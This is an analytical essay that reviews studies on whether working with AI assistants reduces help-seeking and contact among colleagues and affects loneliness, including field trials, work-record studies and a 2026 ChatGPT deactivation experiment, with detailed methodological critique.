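Someone who asks a colleague for help may get a useful answer, but they also reveal that they couldn't manage alone, take up the colleague's time, and may feel that they owe a favour. Researchers call this the help-seeker's dilemma. It gives people reasons to avoid asking even when a colleague could easily help.

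The fear of looking incompetent is partly justified. In a study by Yihao Liu and colleagues, summarised by the University of Illinois, coworkers saw employees who asked them to solve a problem as less competent, but not employees who asked how to solve it themselves. This can affect careers, because supervisors tended to give better evaluations to employees whose coworkers considered them competent. *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (Ciciora, 2021) reports that asking for help to master a task was associated with higher performance ratings.

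People who ask an AI privately don't have to reveal to colleagues that they need help, interrupt anyone or owe a favour. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Zhai and Qu in which people who sought help from AI rather than colleagues felt more independent and less indebted, and this led them to seek more help from AI later.

In *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, Helen Zhao describes a survey of more than 400 people who had been in their jobs for less than six months. Those who most wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to ask AI for help, while those who most wanted to stand out as competent tended to ask colleagues, because asking also shows initiative. Getting help from AI was associated with getting work done faster, and getting help from colleagues was associated with a stronger sense of belonging.

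If newcomers who ask AI turn out to be less close to their teams later on, part of the reason may be that they were already more worried about what their colleagues thought of them. But the survey also suggests that these nervous newcomers have the most to lose. Before AI, they might eventually have had to ask a colleague and found that the colleague was nice about it, whereas now they can put that off for much longer.

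AI may also make workers more reluctant to ask each other for help. Anthropic's engineers reported hearing "have you asked Claude?", and a worker who expects that reply may think that asking a person will make them look unresourceful. Workers who have already used AI may not want to admit it. Chow and colleagues mention research in which people judged coworkers who used AI to be lazier and less competent. Someone with a half-finished, AI-written draft might therefore tidy it up alone rather than show it to anyone.

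### When colleagues can see the AI

Whether colleagues could see the AI use made more difference than any other feature of how people used it. Help-seeking was 0.31 points higher when participants imagined using AI in the team's shared workspace than when they imagined using it privately. Half of the AI situations were private and half were shared, so the average fall of 0.24 points works out at roughly 0.39 for private use and 0.09 for shared use.

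Participants gave several reasons. Sam could already see the background, so they wouldn't have to explain the problem from the beginning. Sam could also see from the record that they had tried to solve it themselves, and they didn't have to admit to using AI. One participant wrote that asking after using AI privately "felt more vulnerable and like more of an imposition".

However, the study did not include a shared workspace without AI. People may find it easier to ask for feedback on work their colleagues can already see, whether or not AI helped produce it. If so, a shared document might help as much as a shared chatbot.

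Using AI visibly might also make colleagues less willing to help. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 coworkers in two waves and also ran a scenario experiment. The more people saw a colleague as working with AI, the less they helped them. They tended to attribute the AI use to laziness or a wish to avoid responsibility, especially when they couldn't easily tell the person's work from the AI's. Sam might therefore get more requests from colleagues who use AI openly and be less inclined to answer them.

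The requests might also take more work to answer. Someone can easily add a coworker to a long exchange with an AI, but the coworker then has to read it and work out the question. Chow and colleagues warn that shared workspaces could overload helpers this way. They suggest the AI could instead help people write a short, clear request, which seems a better use of it.

### From saying to doing

A fall of 0.24 points is modest, about the same as one answer in four dropping by a point. Scores averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 for the four tasks, so participants still leaned towards involving Sam. The score also combines seeking, valuing and using feedback, so a fall could mean that people value Sam's opinion as much as before but don't ask for it, or that they ask just as often but take the answer less seriously.

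Participants may have guessed the purpose of the study too, since each saw situations with and without AI, marked with icons to make the differences clear. They also always rated a situation without AI first. Fatigue from rating ten situations doesn't explain the result, because scores fell by only about 0.01 with each situation.

The bigger problem is that participants only reported what they intended to do. Chow and colleagues point to earlier research that supports using such answers to approximate real decisions, but acknowledge that people don't always do what they say they would. Real behaviour could differ in either direction. Someone who says they would ask Sam may find that Sam is in a meeting, or decide that the slides are good enough. The study may also understate the effect of AI because it prompts people to consider asking Sam, while a worker who gets a decent answer from a chatbot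 may never think of it. On the other hand, people often talk to colleagues for reasons unrelated to the task, which a question about feedback on slides doesn't capture.

Chow and colleagues recruited people who used AI at work at least a few times a week, and excluded anyone who didn't trust it. People who trust AI are more likely to accept its answer without asking anyone else, so the fall would probably be smaller among all office workers. The sample is a better match for people who work mainly with AI, since they presumably trust it at least somewhat. But only 17% of participants worked in software or engineering, and none of the tasks involved code. Chow and colleagues suggest studying software developers next.

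A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Chow and colleagues cite a survey by Yu and colleagues of service employees in China, in which those who worked more with AI sought less help. Those employees may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how much help they sought, but the survey didn't depend on imaginary situations. Because the survey and the experiments have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more likely that using AI leads people to ask their colleagues less.

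### More helping or less asking

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a person can offer more help while asking for less. Someone who has spent the day with AI and wants company may offer to look over a colleague's slides but still take their own questions to a chatbot.

The two sets of experiments also tested different technology. A system that estimates property prices can replace a second opinion on a price, but few other conversations. A chatbot can brainstorm, criticise a draft and explain a spreadsheet, so it could plausibly reduce contact with coworkers even if the pricing system leaves it unchanged.

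The evidence for less asking is also better than the evidence for more helping. People say they would ask colleagues less in situations with AI than in situations without it, although this shows only what they say they would do. The extra helping appears only as one link in a chain of effects, and not when researchers compare the groups as a whole. Tang and colleagues do give reason to think that people who work with AI want company more. But much of the help that people give at work starts with someone asking for it, so if a whole team takes its questions to AI, a colleague who wants to help may get few chances.

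## What field trials and work records show about contact within teams

People don't always do what they tell researchers they would do, so records of their behaviour at work are useful. The largest randomised trial to use such records, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Each company chose which workers took part, and a random half of them got Copilot. Microsoft's software recorded what both groups did for at least four months beforehand and, at most companies, for 24 weeks afterwards.

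### Email and meetings at 66 companies

Workers who got Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Many of them rarely used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on regular users, meaning those who used it in at least half of the weeks. They did this by scaling up the difference between the two randomised groups, because workers who chose to use Copilot regularly may have differed from the rest in other ways. Getting Copilot turned roughly 36% of workers into regular users, and 1.3 hours divided by 0.36 gives about 3.6 hours a week. This assumes that occasional use had no effect on email time, so the true figure for regular users may be lower.

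An asterisk in the table marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance, after allowing for the number of outcomes tested.

| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours* | −3.6 hours* |
| Emails read | 158 | −7* | −21* |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
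| Teams meetings attended | 9.9 | +0.2* | +0.5 |

Regular Copilot users spent almost a third less time on email but replied to about as many conversations. Their time in meetings didn't fall either. The estimates make a fall of more than one email conversation or two minutes of meetings a week unlikely. Users attended slightly more meetings, partly because of large ones in the first month that were probably training sessions.

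Meetings didn't get shorter, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that automatic summaries make meetings more useful, so people move other work into them, such as brainstorming. *Shifting Work Patterns* favours a different explanation, that workers can change how they handle their own inboxes but can't shorten a meeting unless their colleagues agree. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar for workers with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole team starts working with AI.

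It also left out the kinds of contact that AI seems most likely to replace. The meeting figures exclude spontaneous calls. The researchers used call and chat records to work out who worked closely with whom, but did not report whether Copilot changed how much people called or messaged each other. They also did not estimate Copilot's effect on how many different people each worker met one-to-one, which would have been the closest measure of human contact. Workers who report losing contact mostly mean quick questions, which they could stop asking without attending fewer meetings.

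The trial is good evidence that an assistant from 2023 did not reduce scheduled meetings or email conversations over about six months. But that assistant mainly summarised and drafted text, and people in both groups could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT.

### Open-source developers

A study of programmers did find a move away from working with others. GitHub, Microsoft's website where programmers share and discuss code, sells GitHub Copilot, a tool that originally suggested the next lines of code as someone typed. When GitHub launched Copilot in 2022, it gave free access to people who ran highly ranked open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve.

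Manuel Hoffmann and four colleagues used this as a natural experiment in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025). People whose projects ranked just high enough for free access should be much like people whose projects just missed out. If the two groups' behaviour differs sharply after the launch, the tool is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial but much stronger evidence than comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

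The researchers examined the activity of about 187,000 developers. According to MIT Sloan, those with access to the tool did 24.9% less project management and more coding. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann says the effects were strongest in the first year. A summary published by OpenForum Europe attributes the shift partly to "an increase in autonomous rather than collaborative work".

Managing an open-source project largely means dealing with people, for example by answering bug reports and reviewing volunteers' code. The study is therefore some of the best evidence from records that AI can reduce contact between people who work together. But it is about how developers divide up their work, and if they do more work in total, they can spend a smaller share of it on other people without having fewer exchanges. Many of them may also have welcomed the change, since the researchers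 describe coding as what open-source developers prefer to do.

This result may differ from that of the Microsoft 365 trial because someone who runs an open-source project can choose to code and leave the bug reports for later, while an office worker can't cancel a meeting alone. If so, AI would reduce contact first where people are free to choose it, such as when they decide whether to ask a colleague a question.

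### Records from teams using coding agents

The tool that Hoffmann and colleagues studied only suggested code, while today's agents can carry out whole tasks. Agents leave a record of much of their work on public projects, because they propose changes and comment on other people's. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains how researchers can use these records to see which tasks developers give to agents and how developers correct the results.

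So far, this research has mostly examined how people deal with agents. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), for example, collected 54,713 code-review comments that three agents wrote on 341 projects to study how developers responded. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) used a survey and blog posts by early adopters to examine whether developers collaborate with an agent or merely delegate to it. No published study appears to have used calendars, chat messages or code reviews to isolate the effect of coding agents on how much contact teammates have with each other. The evidence on the people who work most heavily with AI therefore includes interviews and surveys but no good measurements of contact.

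Such records would also be easy to misread. Suppose a proposed code change used to get four comments from two colleagues. Now it gets fifteen, ten from a reviewing agent and five from the programmer in reply. The number of comments has almost quadrupled, but none of them come from colleagues.

### Why a message count is not a measure of a relationship

The same thing happened in Ju and Aral's experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). They recruited 2,234 Americans online and randomly paired each with another participant or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but about 95% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

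People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, but they did the whole task without human company. The higher total therefore doesn't show that AI made them more sociable.

Sorting the messages by type helps only partly. Social and emotional messages made up a smaller share of what people sent to AI partners than to human ones, by about 11 percentage points, and task messages made up a larger share. People with human partners apologised for going to get coffee or told each other not to worry, while people with AI partners mostly gave instructions. However, people with AI partners sent so many more messages overall that they probably sent roughly a fifth more social and emotional ones too. The emotional category included attitudes towards the task, so it could have included praise for a picture the AI had just made.

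Even between two people, the number of messages is a weak measure of how well they get on. A one-word "thanks" and a page of careful advice each count as one message. Colleagues may send fewer messages after they start sitting next to each other, because they can talk, and more after they fall out over a project. The partners in Ju and Aral's human pairs were strangers with no reason to expect to meet again, so even their friendliest exchanges were hardly a relationship.

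AI also makes counts of messages between people harder to interpret. Microsoft 365 Copilot can draft replies and summarise long email conversations, so a worker might send a reply that Copilot wrote, and the recipient might read only a summary of it. The log would look the same as if they had written and read the messages themselves, although they had given each other much less attention. The researchers in the Microsoft trial couldn't tell how often this happened, because they had no access to the content of anyone's work.

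Logs are still useful for measuring contact if they separate people from machines. Researchers can use them to see how many colleagues someone exchanges messages with, whether those colleagues reply, and whether the exchanges continue from month to month. But they can't tell from logs whether the exchanges are close and warm, the qualities that Peng and Roth linked to lower loneliness.

### Working with AI or with a colleague

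*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports an experiment at the household goods company Procter & Gamble that measured how people felt when they worked with AI instead of a colleague. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day in an online workshop developing ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as small teams at the company normally do.

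Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and their anxiety, frustration and distress, before and after the task. The table shows how each group differed, in SD, from people who worked alone without AI. For emotions, it shows the difference in how much ratings changed during the task. An asterisk again marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| How people worked | Quality of the proposal | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
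|---|---|---|---|
| In a pair, without AI | +0.24* | +0.27* | +0.14 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37* | +0.46* | −0.23* |
| In a pair, with AI | +0.39* | +0.64* | −0.24* |

People working alone with AI felt at least as good as people working with a colleague and no AI. Their positive emotions were 0.19 SD higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI can fill part of a teammate's social and motivational role.

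Questions about enthusiasm and energy are weak support for that conclusion, because a person can enjoy a task and still miss having company. Participants had also signed up partly to learn about AI, so those who used it may have enjoyed the novelty, which would wear off after months of daily use. The alternative was a video call with a randomly chosen colleague, which is presumably less enjoyable than working with a friend.

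The result doesn't contradict the finding by Tang and colleagues that three days of working with AI made employees lonelier. The Procter & Gamble researchers asked about excitement rather than loneliness, and the AI systems in the two studies were very different.

The results on quality may matter more for human contact than the results on emotions. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs without it. A manager who sees this might stop putting people in pairs, which would reduce contact even if no employee chose to avoid anyone. One reason to keep the pairs is that about 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of those from individuals with AI, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

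### When an AI joins the group

In these experiments, people worked with AI in place of a colleague or alongside one. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, instead made the AI a member of the team and measured how the human members treated each other (*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, July 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the study in detail.

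Eighty undergraduates, in 33 groups, had about 18 minutes to discuss by text whether to send rescuers to a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI that played a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr".

The AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups, but contributed less new information than the students did. The researchers used software to measure how much each person picked up on what others in the group had said. Students in groups with an AI scored 0.065, a third lower than the 0.098 in all-human groups. Other group members also picked up less on what these students said.

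Students with an AI teammate also reported a weaker sense of belonging, averaging 4.58 compared with 5.27 in all-human groups, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. They felt more strongly that some members had more say than others, and that result was clearer. The gap in responsiveness seemed to be there from the start, since it didn't widen during the discussion.

The groups also differed in their number of people. A student in an all-human group had two other people to respond to and be accepted by, while a student in a group with an AI had only one. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that each student also said less in the groups with an AI, even though one would expect each to say more with fewer people present. This suggests that the AI was crowding them out, though a comparison with pairs of students who had no AI would have been more convincing.

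Graffius (2026), a teamwork consultant, argues in *A Critical Analysis of “The Social Cost of an AI Teammate”* that the experiment is really about one talkative AI with little to say. The AI ran on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and kept the same persona throughout. Graffius also notes that the students were new to each other and had no agreed roles. An established team would probably cope better, and could tell the AI to be quiet.

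There is some evidence that the AI's talkativeness was the problem. The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. But with only 16 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it could have talked more because the students weren't getting on and said little.

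An AI might also draw conversation away from people because it is easier to question. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a study of discussions between several people and several AI participants, people often put their questions and criticisms to the AIs and spoke less to each other, even though they considered the human contributions more valuable. They worried that a follow-up question to a person, unlike one to an AI, might sound confrontational and harm relations within the group. Office workers give much the same reason for taking questions to a chatbot, but in this study the people who could have been asked were in the same conversation.

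Both of these studies covered short discussions, and groups may change as they get used to an AI. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 17 student teams through five weekly chats of about ten minutes each. Each team had an AI member that the researchers limited to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in the other eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged their contributions.

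Students consistently found the encouraging AI less helpful than the challenging one, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". In the first session, teams with the encouraging AI had lower ratings than teams with the challenging AI for how well they built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements, but by the end their ratings were higher.

The encouragement may have slowly worked. Or the students may have bonded over putting up with the AI, since the teams that found it least helpful tended to improve the most. Every team had an AI member, so the improvement doesn't show whether the students would have got on better without one.

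## The 2026 experiment that paid ChatGPT users to stop

Zhao and colleagues ran a *deactivation experiment*, a randomised trial in which existing users give up a technology for a set time. They measured loneliness and contact with other people in the same participants over several weeks, including outside work. The Microsoft trial ran for about six months but recorded only what people did at work. Tang and colleagues asked about loneliness, but their workplace experiments lasted three days.

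The lead author, Dora Zhao, explains this choice in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, an interview with Dolan (2026). Many earlier experiments had looked at what happens when people start using AI. AI assistants were already common when her team began planning, and they wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

### How the experiment worked

Between May and July 2026, the researchers recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and were willing to go without AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the controls, to stop for one day. They balanced the two groups by how heavily people used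 ChatGPT and how old their accounts were.

The researchers had the control group give up AI for a day, rather than carry on as normal, because this made the study's purpose harder to guess. They also hoped it would keep dropout rates similar across groups.

Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in their ChatGPT accounts, so it could detect messages sent from a phone or another browser. It couldn't detect the use of a different assistant, such as Claude, on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report this themselves, which could cost them their bonus. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the controls kept to their break.

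All participants could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys. People in the two-week group got another $80 if they kept to the break, while controls got $5.71, one day's pay at the same rate. An OpenAI grant funded part of the participant payments. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, and the results do not reflect well on ChatGPT.

Participants answered one survey before the break, four during it and a final one two weeks after it ended. All six covered loneliness, mood and wider well-being, and the longer ones also covered social support, in-person contact and work. On 11 other days, they filled in a short diary about their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

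For 84.4% of participants, productivity was the most frequent purpose for using AI, or tied for it. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past conversations. But "productivity" included everyday matters such as what to buy, and only 52.8% used ChatGPT for productivity at least once a day. About four-fifths had used AI for social purposes at least occasionally. The participants were fairly ordinary ChatGPT users, and probably few spent their working day directing agents.

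### Less loneliness and more company

The table shows how much the two groups' scores differed during the two weeks, in standard deviations (SD), adjusted for their answers beforehand. A positive number means the two-week group scored higher. An asterisk marks a result unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10* |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18* |
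| Social support | +0.10* |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 |
| Social interactions per day (diary) | +0.15* |
| Time spent socialising per day (diary) | +0.13 |
| Time spent working per day (diary) | −0.05 |

The fall in loneliness was small, at 0.10 SD. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person past about four others in a line of 100 people ordered by loneliness. On the full 20-item UCLA scale, it would be roughly one point, the same as changing one answer by one step. The published figures imply that the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Tang and colleagues' experiments with employees, by contrast, found effects of about 0.5 and 1.2 SD after three days.

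Some people in the two-week group used AI despite promising not to, which probably made the measured fall smaller. If they got no benefit, the fall among those who kept to the break would be about 0.12 SD, which is still small.

The increase in contact is better supported, because it appears in both the longer surveys and the daily diaries. The gap in the number of daily interactions widened by about 0.2 SD over the fortnight. The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but that gap widened too, by about 0.3 SD. Excitement about a new challenge would probably have made the gaps largest in the first few days. The widening fits a slower change better, such as getting back into the habit of asking people for things.

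The researchers found no significant difference in working time, so the results don't support the idea that AI increases contact with friends by shortening working hours. But they recorded hours, not output, so some people may have got less done without AI.

The researchers found no significant effect on mood or wider well-being. People can be slightly less lonely without being noticeably happier, and two weeks may be too short for a change in someone's social life to affect their wider well-being.

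None of these measures separates colleagues from friends and family, so we can't tell how much of the increase in human contact happened at work. Some participants described brainstorming with colleagues, while others asked relatives for recipes.

### Two weeks after the break

Two weeks after the break ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the controls, by 0.16 SD. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because the earlier figure is an average over four surveys during the break, while this one comes from a single survey analysed differently. Both are also imprecise enough that the true effect could have stayed the same or shrunk.

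Why the difference lasted is harder to explain. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the controls, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups. If using AI makes people lonelier, the two-week group's loneliness should have begun to return as they went back to it.

Perhaps people started something during the break that they kept up afterwards, such as a regular lunch with a colleague. The two-week group might also have used other assistants less, which ChatGPT's records wouldn't include. Or the difference might have had little to do with AI. About three-quarters of the two-week group answered this last survey, compared with two-thirds of the controls, so the respondents in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

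The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives at this point, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects take longer to develop. The effects could also come from having completed a difficult task, which would have little to do with AI.

### Heavy users and long-standing users

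The researchers found that people who had used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero. We might expect a larger benefit for heavier users if someone who uses AI all day loses far more human contact than someone who uses it for 15 minutes.

If AI mainly takes up time that people would otherwise spend together, heavy users should have gained most from stopping, because they got back the most hours. The result fits better with the idea that AI removes the reason to ask someone. Three quick questions to a chatbot may replace more conversation than two hours of polishing a report with it.

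But the test can't rule out that the effect depends on hours of use. The published figures are consistent with each extra SD of daily use changing the effect by up to about 0.09 SD in either direction, which is nearly as much as the average effect. People also estimated their own hours, and errors in those estimates would make a real relationship harder to detect. The sample presumably included very few people who used AI all day, so the result may not apply to programmers who do.

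When people stopped using ChatGPT, their loneliness fell more, relative to the controls, if they had been using it for longer. If account age is also measured in standard deviations (SD), as is usual, loneliness fell by about 0.2 SD among people whose accounts were one SD older than average, and hardly at all among people whose accounts were one SD newer than average.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. If so, experiments that introduce people to AI for a few weeks, such as the four-week ChatGPT trial of 2025, could miss most of the effect. Today's figures for new users would also be a poor guide to how AI will affect them in two years.

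However, the researchers couldn't decide who had an old account and who had a new one. Those who signed up soon after ChatGPT's launch may have had different jobs, ages or personalities from those who joined in 2026, and any of these differences could explain why they reacted differently to stopping. The finding would be more convincing if another experiment found the same thing.

### What people said had changed

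At the end of the break, people in the two-week group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. A language model classified 42.3% of the answers as describing little or no change, 41.5% as describing an improvement, and 8.8% as describing worse or mixed interactions.

An average fall of 0.10 SD could come from a large benefit for a few people or a tiny one for nearly everyone, and these answers suggest something in between. They are also one reason to find the result more believable, because fewer participants would have reported that nothing much happened if they had all been trying to say what the researchers wanted to hear.

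Some answers explained what had changed:

- 18.8% described seeking more interaction, for example by staying longer in conversations or contacting people more.
- 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.
- 8.5% felt more present or genuine in conversation.
- 7.7% said they had turned to people for help or interaction that they would otherwise have got from AI.

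The last of these is the kind of displacement that matters most for work, and it amounts to only about 20 people if everyone who finished the study answered. To account for the whole average effect, each of them would have to have become about 1.3 SD less lonely, which is hard to believe. Others may have asked people for help without mentioning it, since the question was about social interactions in general. If they didn't, much of the benefit must have come in other ways, such as from less screen time. In that case, people might have got some of the same benefit from giving up some other use of their devices.

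The researchers also tried to test whether changes in people's social lives explained the fall in loneliness. They used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates indirect effects like those in Tang and colleagues' study. They estimated a fall of 0.025 SD through more time spent socialising after one week and, in a separate analysis, a fall of 0.054 SD through satisfaction with social interactions.

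As with Tang and colleagues' results on sleep, randomisation doesn't rule out other explanations for the second link, here from socialising to loneliness. If someone's sister came to stay during the first week, they would have socialised more that week and might well have been less lonely the next, with or without ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for how sociable and lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for a later visit.

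The result for satisfaction is also weak because satisfaction with social interactions overlaps with loneliness itself. People who are satisfied with their interactions will nearly always score as less lonely, so the analysis is partly circular. Zhao and colleagues describe it as exploratory and say only that changes in social interaction may have contributed.

### Paid volunteers who knew their group

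Participants who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks knew which group they were in, unlike patients in a drug trial, who can be given a placebo. They had agreed to stop using AI and were then asked repeatedly about loneliness and socialising, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected to find.

The one-day break for controls helps only a little. Everyone had agreed to go without AI in return for $40 a week, so participants asked to stop for only a day could have worked out that they were in the comparison group. Knowing their group can change people's behaviour as well as their answers. Someone who thinks of the fortnight as a "detox" may decide to see friends more, and their contact would then really increase, but because of that idea rather than the absence of ChatGPT.

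The experiment found no effect on mood, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. People who wanted to please the researchers, or who were proud of sticking with it, would probably have reported being happier too. But they could have believed more specifically that AI makes people less sociable, and answered accordingly.

The difference in pay adds to the problem. The two-week group could earn a bonus 14 times as large as the controls could, so they had more reason to take the whole study seriously, including the diaries. Paying controls the same $80 for completing all their surveys would have removed this difference and probably kept more of them in the study.

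The people who agreed to take part may also not be typical of AI users. A programmer whose job depends on coding agents would be unlikely to give them up for two weeks for $80. If the volunteers were people who could easily manage without AI, the effect might be larger among people who can't. Or they may already have suspected that they used it too much, and so been especially likely to benefit from a break. Randomisation makes the two groups of volunteers comparable at the start, but it doesn't correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else.

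### More abstainers than controls finished

If different kinds of people drop out of each group, randomisation no longer guarantees a fair comparison at the end. In this experiment, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74.3% of the controls. The two-week group's completion rate was higher despite its harder task, very likely because of the $80.

This could produce a difference even if giving up AI had no effect. Suppose people whose social lives picked up in June had less time for surveys. Those in the control group might stop answering because they had little money at stake, while equally busy people in the two-week group kept answering to get the bonus. The remaining controls would then be lonelier on average than the people remaining in the two-week group.

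A rough calculation, not from Zhao and colleagues, shows how much the uneven dropout could matter at worst. It uses an approach the economist David Lee set out in 2009. If the two-week group had dropped out at the same rate as the controls, about 36 of the 263 people who finished, or 13.6%, would have left. Nobody knows which 36, but in the worst case they were the least lonely people in the group. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the least lonely 13.6% raises the average loneliness of everyone else by about 0.25 SD. The apparent fall of 0.10 SD would then become a rise of 0.15 SD.

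This extreme assumption slightly exaggerates the problem, because the researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, and people's changes in loneliness vary less than their scores do. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.8, the worst case is a shift of about 0.15 SD, still larger than the effect they found.

For unequal dropout to account for the whole effect, the 36 would need to have ended up about 0.74 SD less lonely than the other finishers. That is a big gap to expect between people who would complete a study for $6 and people who would need $80. A gap of 0.3 SD is easier to imagine, and it would account for about 0.04 SD, or two-fifths of the effect. So unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain a good part of it.

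Zhao and colleagues checked for this by reweighting the results so that finishers who resembled the dropouts counted for more. The estimates were similar in size and direction. Their main analysis also uses the surveys people completed before dropping out, so it doesn't depend entirely on those who finished. Both methods help if the dropouts differed in ways the researchers had measured, such as age or loneliness at the start, but neither can correct for things they didn't measure, such as how busy people were in June.

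The reweighted analysis also resembles the one the researchers originally planned, which compared loneliness at the start and the end. They later chose a method that uses all the surveys during the break, and the similar estimates suggest that this choice didn't create the effect. But the main result is only narrowly statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, and the study was designed to detect effects three times the size of the one it found.

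### Compared with giving up Facebook

Economists had already used deactivation experiments to study social media. Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran two large ones before the 2020 US election, in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The control groups gave up the platform for only the first week. Zhao and colleagues followed this design by asking their control group to stop using ChatGPT for a day.

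Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. These effects are even smaller than the ChatGPT experiment's effect on loneliness, but the outcomes are different. The closest comparison is with Zhao and colleagues' measure of mood, which showed no significant effect.

That doesn't mean a break from Facebook improves people's mood more than a break from AI, because the ChatGPT experiment, with 625 participants, could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.06 SD. In its follow-up survey, the two-week group's mood was 0.076 SD better than the controls', though in such a small sample that difference could easily be due to chance.

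The earlier trials make it more plausible that taking away a popular technology can have a small effect on people's lives. Zhao and colleagues note that some of those trials also found that people did more with others offline. But participants in all these trials knew what they had given up, so agreement between the trials can't show that this knowledge didn't bias the results.

Quitting Facebook also takes away a way of keeping up with friends, so some of any increase in face-to-face contact afterwards may only replace what people used to do online. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for recipes loses no contact with people, so an increase in contact after an AI break is closer to a pure gain.

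### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Even if people become less lonely when they stop using AI, that does not show that they became lonelier when they started. Unlike someone who never used it, a person who gives up AI after two years has organised their work around it and may have forgotten how they used to manage.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this disruption. The researchers asked frequent AI users in South Korea to go without AI for four working days and keep a diary, then analysed the experiences of ten of them, six of whom were students. Participants found search engines frustrating, misjudged how long tasks would take, and accepted lower standards in their writing. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again. One private English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

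Participants were also reluctant to ask people for help. One worried about being a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. But going without AI pushed them towards asking people anyway, and two found human help more useful than AI. Another thought that if the study had lasted a year, people would have discussed things more.

This supports the idea that AI removes a reason to ask people for help, but a short break may exaggerate the effect. People who have just lost their usual tool get stuck more often than people who never had it, so they may need more help for a while. Someone who puts off chores for two weeks also has more free evenings, but only until they have to do those chores.

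A short break could also understate the effect. If someone has let a friendship lapse over two years of asking AI instead, reviving it may take more than two weeks. A programmer who gives up agents for two weeks might start asking teammates questions again, but the teammates, who still have AI, would have no new reason to come to the programmer. To measure how AI has changed contact within a team, researchers would have to take it away from the whole team.

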